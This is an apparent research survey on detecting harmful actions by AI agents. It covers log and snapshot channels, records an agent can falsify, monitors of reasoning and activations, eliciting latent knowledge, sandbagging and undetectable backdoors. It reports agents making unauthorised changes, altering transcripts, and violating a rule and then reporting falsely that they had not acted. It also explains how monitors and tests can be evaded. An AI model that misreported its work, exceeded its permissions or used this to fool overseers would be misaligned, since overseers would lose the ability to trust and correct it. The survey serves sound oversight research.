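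The warning can still be useful for other decisions. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the line alone affects whether to inspect a run only when losing a backup is between about 400 and 1,600 times as bad as an inspection. Adding the warning widens that range to between about 320 and 1,900 times. This is why Blackwell's comparison covers every decision problem, not just one measure of accuracy.

### Records of what ran and what changed

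System-level records, such as those AgentSpy keeps, distinguish runs that start the same script but open different files or contact different hosts. If the backup storage is attached to the server as a folder, the server's record can show the path of each deleted file. If the script instead sends a command to the storage machine, the deletion happens there and the server's record may show only the connection, so the overseer also needs the storage machine's records.

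Another approach is to compare the environment before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 224 tasks on copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. It takes a snapshot of the database tables at the start and end of each run and lists every record that the run added, deleted or modified. Each task specifies the changes it should produce and the fields to ignore, such as timestamps. A run fails if it makes any other change. In the cleanup example, comparing the storage machine's files before and after the run would show that the backup had gone, no matter how the script deleted it.

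Many tests of agents don't check for unintended changes. The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested result exists at the end, so they pass an agent that also created a duplicate or changed an unrelated record. A separate audit of tasks that only asked for information, and so required no changes, found that one kind of agent made changes in 9 of 465 tasks and another in 2 of 466. The same work cites AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, as one that does check for unintended changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a reference version in 507 business cases, which also reveals duplicates and changes to unrelated records.

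Unrequested changes are more common in tasks designed to tempt the agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. For example, the agent might have to answer a customer's email about an outage that has a linked internal ticket. Commenting on that ticket would go beyond the request. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change.

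That figure overstates the problem for clear requests. In 45 of the tasks, the request was deliberately ambiguous, and the model should have asked a question. These tasks had no goal that a run could fail, and any change counted as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change. The tests also used older models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

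The checker in that benchmark works from the tool calls in each transcript, so the transcripts already contained enough information to tell these runs from the well-behaved ones, though the goal check did not distinguish them. The benchmark added a list of the changes the user had authorised. A before-and-after comparison also needs such a list, because the comparison shows that somebody commented on a ticket but not whether the user wanted the comment.

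Sometimes no snapshot can supply the missing fact. If a user asks for a colleague's "Q3 Plan" email to be forwarded and there are two emails with that title, the final state of the mailbox is the same whichever one the user meant. Only the user knows which one that was. Every model had system instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks.

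Snapshots also miss anything that leaves the stored data as it was. An agent may read private files without changing anything, or give itself a permission and remove it before the second snapshot. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copied services because notifications don't affect how well an agent does the task, but an overseer might care a great deal about an unwanted notice sent to a company's outside partners.

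A snapshot of the agent's machine can also fail to show that data has left it. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent had already found the right data. It then uploaded the data to a public website without permission to get a web address that its browsing tool could cite. A network log would show the connection to that website even if the agent's files hadn't changed.

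A tool's reply is also no substitute for a snapshot. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined the simulated tools that benchmarks give to agents. In MedAgentBench, a benchmark based on medical records, the software returns the message "executed successfully" for each accepted change but never changes any record. The grader then treats that message as evidence, but it can't show that a record changed, because it would be the same either way.

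AgentDojo, another benchmark, has the opposite problem. Its car-rental tool repeats the requested end time in its reply but doesn't store it. Two bookings that differ only in end time therefore leave the same data in the database, so an overseer also needs the transcript to tell them apart.

### Records held by others, and records of the set-up

People affected by an agent's actions can often see what the overseer can't. In the shop example, Alice knows her own address, so asking her to confirm it would show whether the reply was correct or leaked Bob's address. A company whose systems an agent enters may also have logs of the visit, as Hugging Face did.

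Such records often arrive late, and they may not show who was responsible, as with the posts on the German wiki. Affected parties may also notice nothing, as happened at two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Silence from a third party is therefore weak evidence of safety. A shop won't get a complaint from a customer who never reads the message, but it will know that the customer hasn't replied if it requires confirmation before sending a parcel.

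A verified record of the environment's configuration lets an overseer distinguish set-ups that look the same in a transcript. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, for example, a test connection from inside each machine would have revealed the configuration mistake before the exercise began.

Bühler and colleagues reduce the risk of such mistakes by building each environment from a written specification and starting every run from the same disk image. But they had to leave out 10 of their benchmark's 87 tasks because they couldn't reproduce the required software in their set-up. A specification also doesn't control what an outside service holds or how it behaves.

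For the cleanup script, the overseer could compare the configuration file with its last approved version and see the added backup folder before the script ran. A digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, would show only that the file had changed.

Configuration records can help explain an agent's conduct, although they show only what the agent was able to do. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, agents told to use only local files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service. A fault in their environment had stopped them from reading each other's files.

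The table summarises what each kind of record adds.

| Record | What it separates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the script's log | Nothing that the first copy merges | Everything the first copy misses |
| Listing of the backup directory | Whether the backup file is there | Whether the file is readable, and whether other copies exist |
| System-level record | Runs that start different programs, open different files or contact different hosts | Activity on other machines, and whether an action was authorised |
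| Before-and-after comparison | Runs that leave different data behind | Reading, changes that the agent reversed, and effects outside the snapshot |
| Affected third party's record | Runs that affect that party differently | Effects the party didn't record, and often who caused them |
| Verified configuration record | Environments with different software, access or permissions | What the agent did with them |

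### Records the agent can influence

Even the directory listing can mislead if the agent can write to the storage machine. The agent could delete the backup and create an empty file with the same name.

Mahran calculates how much an agent can hide when it controls one channel completely and every other channel still gives its true reading. The overseer cross-checks the channels and rejects any set of readings that no single state could produce. If the true state is s, the agent can then make the overseer believe in a different state s′ exactly when

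- all the other channels give the same readings in s and s′, and
- the controlled channel gives different readings in s and s′.

This holds because the other channels still show their readings for s. If any of them would read differently in s′, its current reading contradicts the false one. Otherwise, the agent can fake s′ just by making its own channel show what it would show in s′.

Suppose the overseer sees only the agent's final report, which the agent controls, and the amount of free space on the server. The free space is the same whether or not the backup exists, so the agent can delete the backup and report that it is intact without being detected. If the overseer also has a true listing of the storage machine's contents, the listing will contradict that report. The agent can still lie undetected about anything the listing and the free space don't show, such as whether it read the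 configuration file first.

Both of Mahran's conditions can fail in practice. An overseer who reads only the final report isn't cross-checking anything. The agent may also be able to alter the other channels, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts. A log is therefore an independent channel only if the agent can't change it, which rules out logs on a machine that the agent administers.

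An agent may also do harm without falsifying any record. If it knows which states look the same through the overseer's channels, it can choose a harmful act that looks the same as a safe one, as the malicious script did when it added a Git remote inside the permitted folder.

### When the overseer doesn't know which records are false

Mahran's overseer can reject a contradictory set of records but may not know which record is false or what happened. Control engineers have studied this problem for physical systems in which an attacker can arbitrarily falsify the readings of up to q unidentified sensors.

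According to *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018), an attack on up to q sensors can be detected only if the remaining sensors still determine the system's state when any q sensors are removed. Recovering the true state requires that this hold when any 2q are removed. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) gives the 2q condition as both necessary and sufficient for linear systems.

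Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that if an attacker can corrupt q sensors, the overseer can always identify the true state only if every two states give different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states, s and s′, differ on only 2q sensors, those sensors can be split into two groups of q. Suppose the first group shows its readings for s and the second shows its readings for s′. The true state could be s, with the second group corrupted, or s′, with the first group corrupted. The overseer sees the same readings in both cases, so it can't tell which state is the true one.

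Suppose the overseer has three checks on the backup: a directory listing, a test restore, and the storage provider's count of the space in use. Each would be enough to answer the question if it were accurate. If at most one can be false, any answer that two of them support must be right. With only two checks, a disagreement shows that one is false but not which. In general, when each check is sufficient alone, the overseer needs q + 1 checks to detect up to q false ones and 2q + 1 to determine the right answer. If an attacker may have corrupted half or more of the checks, no method can guarantee the right answer.

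*Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) applies the 2q condition to a class of nonlinear systems. The two-group argument doesn't depend on the system's equations, so it also applies to logs and reports, provided each state has one true reading on each channel. An overseer can tell safe states from harmful ones without recovering the whole state if every safe state differs from every harmful one on at least 2q + 1 channels.

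q must include everything that a single failure or attack could corrupt. Three dashboards that read from the same database are effectively one sensor, and so are three logs on a machine where the agent has administrator rights.

Finding the false records can also take a lot of computation. Mao and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large system. This rarely matters for an overseer with a few channels. With ten channels and at most two false ones, the overseer has only 45 pairs to try leaving out.

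Noise is a more practical difficulty, because a small false reading can pass as ordinary measurement error. Lee and colleagues prove that such readings can cause only a limited error in the estimated state. This limit is reassuring if the state is a temperature, but much less so if the state is whether a backup exists.

### Full checks on a random sample

Some records take too much time or labour to collect or examine for every run. A full test restore may take hours, and reading long transcripts closely can be labour-intensive, as METR found. An overseer can instead check a random sample of runs thoroughly.

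Suppose the overseer checks 5% of runs, and a check always reveals any harm. A single harmful act then has a 5% chance of being caught. If the agent commits n harmful acts in separate runs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If an overseer checks a random 5% of an agent's acts, and a check always reveals harm, the chance of catching at least one of twenty harmful acts is 64%. It takes 59 harmful acts for that chance to reach 95%. On average, nineteen go undetected before the overseer catches one. Random checks are useful against small harms that an agent repeats, but they offer little protection against one disastrous act. If a check reveals only half of the harms it examines, the chance of catching each harmful act falls from 5% to 2.5%.

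The agent must not be able to predict which runs the overseer will check. The overseer could choose the runs after they finish, but it must then keep the evidence until it chooses. For a before-and-after comparison, it would have to save the first snapshot of every run, even though it will compare only one in twenty.

A cheap record can help to decide where to look. In the earlier example of 100,000 cleanups, 100 deleted the backup, and the 40 GB line appeared in 20,030 runs that included 50 of the harmful ones. Suppose the overseer can afford 5,000 checks:

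| How the overseer uses 5,000 checks | Lost backups found, on average |
|---|---|
| At random among all runs | 5 |
| At random among runs with the line | 12.5 |
| Half among runs with the line, half among the others | 7.8 |

Checking only runs with the line finds the most losses as long as harmful runs keep producing the line at the same rate. But an agent that learned to free less than 40 GB at a time would not produce the line, so its runs would never be checked. Dividing the checks between runs with and without the line finds fewer losses at first, but gives every run at least a 3% chance of being checked.

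Random checks also let the overseer estimate how much harm the routine records miss, which those records can't show on their own. If the overseer checked 5,000 runs at random and found no harm, it could be 95% confident that the rate of harm was below 0.06%. That rate would still allow up to about 60 lost backups in 100,000 runs, and the estimate covers only harms that the full check can reveal.

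The results can also be used in training. If the overseer checks one run in twenty and multiplies the penalty for a harmful run by twenty, the average penalty for harm is the same as if it had checked every run. This gives an agent a reason to read the configuration file even when the raters see only its transcript. But the training signal becomes much noisier, because most harmful runs receive no penalty and the rest receive a very large one.

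## Can an agent's reasoning or activations reveal the missing state?

Developers can also record an agent's reasoning and activations. Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. Either record can distinguish runs that look the same from outside. Suppose one cleanup agent runs the script believing it to be harmless, and another has read the configuration file and runs it anyway. Their commands and closing messages may be identical, but their reasoning and activations probably differ.

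These two agents differ in what they know and what they intend. The overseer also wants to know whether the backup is gone, which is a fact about the storage machine. The agent's internal records can show this only if the agent has learned it, by reading the file or inferring it from something else it has read.

### Before the agent learns the decisive fact

*The Agent Knew* proves this limit with pairs of simulated workplaces that differ in a single fact. In one pair, the user asks the agent to bring a monthly cloud bill of $8,240 below $5,000. Stopping one group of servers would save $3,400. In the unauthorised world, their record shows that another team has reserved them and that nobody may stop them. In the authorised world, the agent may stop them. Everything else is the same, including the random seed for the agent's random choices.

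Both runs start with the same instructions. While the agent has read the same text in both worlds, its activations are the same, and with the same seed it takes the same next action. The tools then give the same reply, until one reply contains the decisive fact. Let C be everything the agent has read and written before that reply. For any monitor M that works from C, or from activations computed from C,

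Pr(M flags | unauthorised) = Pr(M flags | authorised),

so M can't separate the two worlds better than chance. The experiments agree. For violations that agents committed before seeing the decisive fact, the monitors' AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. For violations after that point, it was between 0.77 and 0.95.

The activations are a garbling of the agent's text. Like a summary of a log, they contain no information about the missing state that the full text lacks. Reading them can therefore reduce the knowledge and utilisation losses, but not the irreducible loss for someone who already has the full text.

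Before the agent reads the fact, a monitor could still flag that the agent is about to act without checking, but it would do so equally often in both worlds.

### After the agent has read it

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. The agents took actions after reading that they were not allowed in 2% (Qwen3.8) to 13% (Gemma-4) of episodes. To forecast these violations, the researchers trained a linear readout, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations. They compared it with a text classifier trained on the same cases and with a language model that had no special training and read the agent's reasoning.

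The table gives the AUROC for each. "At the decision" means after the agent has written its reasoning but before it writes the tool call.

| What the monitor had to separate from violations | Activations | Text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after reading the fact: runs that stayed within the rules | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| At the decision: all other actions | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
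| At the decision: the same action when authorised | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| At the decision: other actions in the unauthorised world | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |

Just after the agent reads the fact, the activations predict slightly better than text monitors, but still only weakly (0.58). Once the agent has written its plan, text monitors predict equally well, and they are better at distinguishing a violation from the same action when authorised, probably because the permission is written in the text. The activation readout's main advantage at that stage is that it needs about a billionth of the language model's computation.

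At its chosen threshold, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of authorised actions. The results are good, but most alarms would still be false if only one in fifty of these actions were a violation.

The readout also tracks the agent's belief about its permission, which may be false. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the text that tools return. When an attacker signed the instruction in the user's name, the agents treated it as a genuine request, and the readout didn't flag the resulting actions. A new readout, fitted on 29 AgentDojo tasks, separated agents that followed a planted instruction from agents doing ordinary work, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98. The activations therefore held signs of the attack that the original readout didn't measure.

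Failing to find a fact in a model's activations is also only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Another probe tried to recover the decisive fact at the moment of the violation. It succeeded 94% of the time for the model Muse but only 3% for gpt-oss, although both had the fact in their text. Gpt-oss may have ignored the fact or stored it in a form that this probe couldn't read.

### Asking permission afterwards

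Some agents broke the rule first and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. In the cloud example, Muse stopped the reserved servers and then wrote in its reasoning, "We stopped without permission, which violates policy." It then asked the other team for permission to stop them, and the team refused. In its final report, Muse wrote that it had been unable to stop the servers.

The person who receives such a request can't tell from its wording whether the action has already happened. A log of the agent's actions shows the order of events, and in this case the agent's reasoning would have shown it too.

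Across 1,081 violations by three of the models, the final report was false in 70% of cases with a late request and 8% of the others. Part of this difference comes from which model was acting. Muse made late requests much more often than the others, and its reports were false about 70% of the time with or without one. Among violations by the same model on the same type of task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request, compared with nearly nine times overall. A late request was a much stronger warning sign for Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, which seldom made one.

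Forgetting explains few of these false reports. When the agents received an accurate log of their actions just before writing the report, the share of false reports after a late request fell only from 80% to 71%.

Activations helped most when the agents had a reason to withhold information. Under ordinary instructions, the text classifier predicted false reports better than the readout, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.67. When the researchers told the agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning because a monitor was reading it, the readout scored 0.81, the text classifier 0.78, and the language model reading the reasoning 0.65. The text classifier also used the agent's actions and the replies it had received, so even here most of the evidence was available outside the activations. The researchers didn't test agents trained to hide their intentions from the readout, and they cite other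 work in which models learned to evade monitors of this kind.

### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, studies the value of written reasoning on a larger scale. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's behavior, such as whether the agent is cheating. This ability depends on both the agent's records and the monitor. For example, reasoning written in French doesn't help a monitor that can't read French.

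Their score multiplies two rates that balanced accuracy averages:

score = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor approves).

A coin flip scores 0.25, while a monitor that flags everything scores 0, even though its balanced accuracy is 50%. The product of two numbers is never more than the square of their average, so Xu's bound on balanced accuracy implies that the score can't exceed (½ + ½ TV)².

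Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test. The first changes the agent's input and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's answer. The second uses mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solutions, and checks whether the monitor can find one of them in the agent's reasoning. The third uses conduct that can be verified directly. For instance, an agent that passes every test in an impossible programming task must have tampered with the tests.

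Whether an input changed an answer depends on comparing two runs, one with the input and one without, so the first kind of test needs a different score. Suppose an agent picks one of four answers at random, so it matches a hint 25% of the time by luck. When it sees the hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so its answer matches the hint 85% of the time. From these totals alone, a tester can be sure only that the hint caused at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the matches. The hint actually caused 80 of the 85 points, or 94%. Guan and colleagues give full marks on the first part of the score to any monitor that flags at least 71% of the matches, so a monitor can get full marks while missing a quarter of the answers that the hint caused.

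Monitors that saw only the agents' actions and final answers did moderately well. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did significantly better, and those that saw everything usually did best. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking and the agents were of its generation or older, so the scores themselves are out of date. The advantage of reasoning over actions also comes partly from the choice of tests, since many of them are about why an agent did something.

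The exceptions include a group of tests in which a missing image or broken tools made the task impossible, and some agents claimed to have completed it anyway. Their reasoning sometimes contained no sign of the lie, probably because such a lie takes no planning. Guan and colleagues also found a few cases during training in which an agent's final message misled the monitor, so an extra record can make a real monitor less accurate, even though it couldn't do so to an ideal one.

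### Why access to reasoning may not last

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models reveal so much in their reasoning. First, they sometimes have to write their reasoning down. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces each word. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write something down and read it again, so a long enough chain of steps must pass through the text. Second, models trained on human writing tend to think aloud even when they don't need to.

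A model needs to write out its reasoning only on hard tasks. A complicated plan to sabotage a project and avoid detection may require written reasoning, but running an unread cleanup script does not. Even on a hard task, the model might write only the harmless part of its reasoning, or use words in ways people can't interpret. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations.

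They expect several developments to make reasoning less useful to overseers:

- Longer training on outcomes alone may let the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers may reward reasoning for being short or looking acceptable, which gives a model a reason to leave things out.
- Rewarding good-looking answers may have the same effect indirectly, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning.
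- New designs may let models do long chains of reasoning in their activations, without writing anything.
- More capable models may realise that someone is reading their reasoning and disguise it.

The evidence on how training affects monitorability is mixed. Guan and colleagues followed two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable drop in the middle of the second run. They also rewarded a smaller model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, and later sometimes consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". When they penalised another model for mentioning three topics, including cheating on its training tasks, monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations, so a developer running fewer evaluations could easily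 have missed the drop.

A simpler check is whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade both, and several leading models of the time scored high. They present the check as a way to notice gradual decline in these scores, not as a test of whether a model can hide its reasoning when it tries.

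### The diamond and the tampered camera

A monitor of reasoning or activations needs examples with known answers, at least to check that it works. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to tell the truth about events that people can't judge for themselves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some of these stop a thief, but others let the thief take the diamond and make the camera keep showing one.

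The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, since it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after the real one is gone. The developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence and hope that its answers will be honest in the other cases too.

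Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" expresses the predictor's inferences in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
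| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief crudely covers the camera | An obvious fake picture | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A thief tampers undetectably | A diamond | No reliable label | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first three rows can go into the training data, and both reporters get all three right, so training error can't distinguish the honest reporter from the human simulator. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

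The human simulator has access to the predictor's internal calculations, but its answer depends only on the observations, O(s). The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that the simulator must therefore give the same answer about a safe diamond and a stolen one when the observations are identical.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find a plan that defeats every camera. They also consider getting better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case truthfully. This would rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer, but not one that copies a viewer thorough enough to check for every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the vault's AI might still exploit something that neither the people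 nor their assistants understand.

Christiano and colleagues make worst-case arguments. They reject a method if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, so they don't show that training usually produces a human simulator. This standard also makes a solution hard to find. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a contest in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but none solved the problem. The Center then turned to a different approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which looks for differences in how the model reaches its prediction when the diamond really stays and when someone tampers with the cameras.

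### Early tests with scripted tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a testable version of the vault. In one of its four datasets, each case is a short Python program with a list, called a vault, that initially contains a diamond. A robber and a protector each change things, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one tampered case, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has fixed the other two measurements at their passing values.

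The data reproduce the developers' side of the problem. On a trusted set of 5,000 simple programs, the measurements always match the truth. On an untrusted set of 20,000 more complicated programs, all three measurements are positive in about half the cases, but the diamond is gone in a fifth of those. The method being tested is given the measurements but not the truth, and it must score programs that keep the diamond higher than those that only appear to.

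Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. Their models were small by current standards, and people had scripted the tampering in this dataset, so no AI had learned it to get a reward. Unlike in the cleanup example, the model is given the whole program, and a model trained on the true answers could classify the cases easily. The evidence was therefore present, and the difficulty was getting a model to report it without training it on those answers.

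### Where the problem stands in 2026

No known method guarantees an honest reporter, and there is now a proof that one large class of methods can't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) first distinguishes truth from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. The cleanup agent that reports deleting only old logs is honest but not truthful if the backup is gone. Honest answers are also truthful when the agent is capable enough and has enough evidence to find the right answer.

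They then consider an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. In the first case, the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, such as always missing one kind of bug. The agent gets the most reward by repeating those mistakes, so every agent that is fully successful in training ends up simulating the engineer.

Now suppose every label in the training data is correct, but the engineer would make mistakes on harder code that isn't in the data. An agent that honestly judges the code and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict both earn full reward. If the training method doesn't favor either agent, it may produce either one. More labels of the same kind don't change this, because both agents get those right too.

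The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely the dishonest agent is. Training methods favour some agents over others that score equally, and some methods may favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the agent's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they leave aside the harder case in which the agent's concepts have no human equivalent. They don't propose a solution.

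Two other proposals aim to influence which agent emerges. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under many levels of oversight and tells it which level applies, so that developers can later ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This relies on the model generalizing correctly beyond the evaluators it was trained with. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a model that expresses its reasoning about hidden causes as plain statements with probabilities, and words facts differently from things people say. An overseer could then ask what is true rather than what a person would claim. The paper presents this as a partial solution because it covers only knowledge the model can put into words.

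Activation readouts look more promising because they have already worked on real models, but they face a similar difficulty. *The Agent Knew* could train its readout because both worlds were built for the experiment, so the authorised actions were known. The readout generalised fairly well to new kinds of task, with an AUROC of 0.81, but failed on the forged instructions until it was given new labelled examples. If nobody can check a fact, there are no such examples and no direct way to find out that the readout has failed.

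## Which misbehaviour can no observation channel reveal?

People call misbehaviour undetectable for several reasons, most of which still leave an overseer something to try, though some cases are harder. For example, somebody who reads only the cleanup transcript can't detect that a backup was lost, but a list of the files on the storage machine would reveal the loss.

| Why the overseer can't detect it | Example | What would help |
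|---|---|---|
| The present channels show the same records for the safe and harmful states | A lost backup, judged from the transcript | A channel that separates the two states |
| No channel separates them before the overseer must decide | A disk failure that hasn't happened yet | More time, or a judgement of the risk |
| The system behaves exactly like a safe one | A model that hides an ability during tests | Evidence other than its behaviour |
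| Finding the difference takes too much computation | A backdoor protected by cryptography | Control over how the model is trained |

### Facts that do not exist yet

Suppose an agent is replacing a company's only backup. It deletes the old copy first and then spends an hour making the new one. The deletion does harm only if the database's disk fails during that hour, and the overseer can't learn in advance from any log or witness whether the disk will fail. If the disk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day, the chance for that hour is about 1 in 24,000.

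The overseer can still object to the plan, because making the new copy first would avoid the risk and needs only some extra storage. The verdict should depend on that risk, which the overseer can observe when deciding, even though it can't observe the outcome then.

Sometimes the fact exists but the record of it arrives after the deadline, as with a slow test restore. The overseer then has to hold the action for longer.

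### Imitating a weaker system

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to show that it lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a server. A model with that ability could hide it by answering the tests as a weaker model would, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran proves two theorems about when sandbagging can work. Both use the partitions introduced earlier, where each cell contains the inputs that look the same to an observer.

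Let A be the evaluator and B the model it tests.

**Imitation.** Suppose B can tell apart any two inputs that A can. Then B can exactly reproduce the behaviour of any system that responds only to the distinctions A makes. It can also pass every test that A can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer.

Suppose two inputs look the same to B, and no single answer is acceptable for both. If A tries both, B must fail on at least one.

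The first theorem holds because each of B's cells lies inside one of A's, so B can use a function h to compute A's view of an input from its own view, x. If the weaker system applies a rule E to A's view, B can compute E(h(x)) and give the same answer every time. The second theorem holds because B gives the same answer to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

A judge who marks worked solutions by reading only the final digit can't detect a model that also checks the reasoning but answers as though it had read only the digit. The judge can catch a model that misreads 8 as 3, because it answers both digits the same way and so fails one of them. If the judge starts to read the reasoning too, a model that keeps hiding its ability will fail on flawed solutions, but so will a model that can't follow them. The judge then holds models to a higher standard but still can't tell whether a model that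 fails is hiding its ability or lacks it.

Mahran extends this to any weaker system C whose distinctions B can also make. If B imitates C exactly, no evaluator that sees only behaviour can tell them apart, however perceptive it is. Treating failure as a sign of concealment makes things worse, because in a test that covers every input, it flags every model that really cannot make a distinction the evaluator makes, and never flags a stronger model that pretends to be the evaluator's equal.

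The theorems assume that a model's answer depends only on what it perceives of the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. Any random choices count as part of the input. If the evaluator can't control that randomness, a model that confuses two inputs may still pass on both by luck, with a probability of at most one quarter. Testing each input five times reduces the probability of passing every time to less than 1 in 1,000.

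The imitation theorem proves that a suitable rule for answering exists, but doesn't show that B can find or compute it. B also needs to know how the weaker system behaves, including its mistakes. The detection theorem requires the evaluator to try both inputs of a confused pair. Nobody can test every possible input, and Mahran doesn't estimate how many tests it would take to find such a pair.

Real concealment is often imperfect. As Mahran recounts, Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform, and scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and could often recover the ability by training the models on a few good demonstrations. These results are consistent with the theorem because it covers the behaviour of an unchanged model, and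 both noise and further training change the model. The results are encouraging, but researchers mostly induced the concealment themselves, through instructions or training. A model that had learned to hide an ability on its own might be harder to expose.

Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on behaviour can't show that a model lacks an ability unless it assumes that the model is cooperating.

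### What passing a test says about other situations

A developer may also want to know a model's disposition, meaning how it would act in every situation, including those that nobody has tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests can't establish this under three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour may depend on clues that a test is under way.
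- There are two dispositions that produce the same behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour elsewhere.

Every possible test record then has the same probability under both dispositions, so no rule applied to the records can determine which disposition the model has.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and follows with little further argument once two such dispositions exist. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the harmful one. It rules out a certificate based on behaviour alone, but passing a varied set of tests can still be good evidence.

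In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always crosses carefully. Another does so only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava, so the two agents' test records are identical. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

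Evaluators can limit this problem by making tests look more like deployment. Let I be the mutual information between what the agent sees and whether it is in a test or in deployment, assuming the two are equally likely. The total variation distance between the agent's behaviour in the two settings is then at most √(2I).

For the guardrails, *I* is about 0.216, so the bound is 66%. The real limit is 50%, because the agent sees something new in only half of the deployment layouts. If *I* were zero, the agent would behave the same on average in both settings. But a very small *I* doesn't rule out catastrophic behaviour, because a trigger that appears in one deployment run in 100,000 barely changes *I*, and the agent could do something catastrophic on that run.

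### Differences that take too much computation to find

An overseer could next examine the model's weights, which usually differ between a model that hides an ability and one that lacks it. But even complete access to the weights may not be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor, a hidden response to specially altered inputs, that nobody else can feasibly detect.

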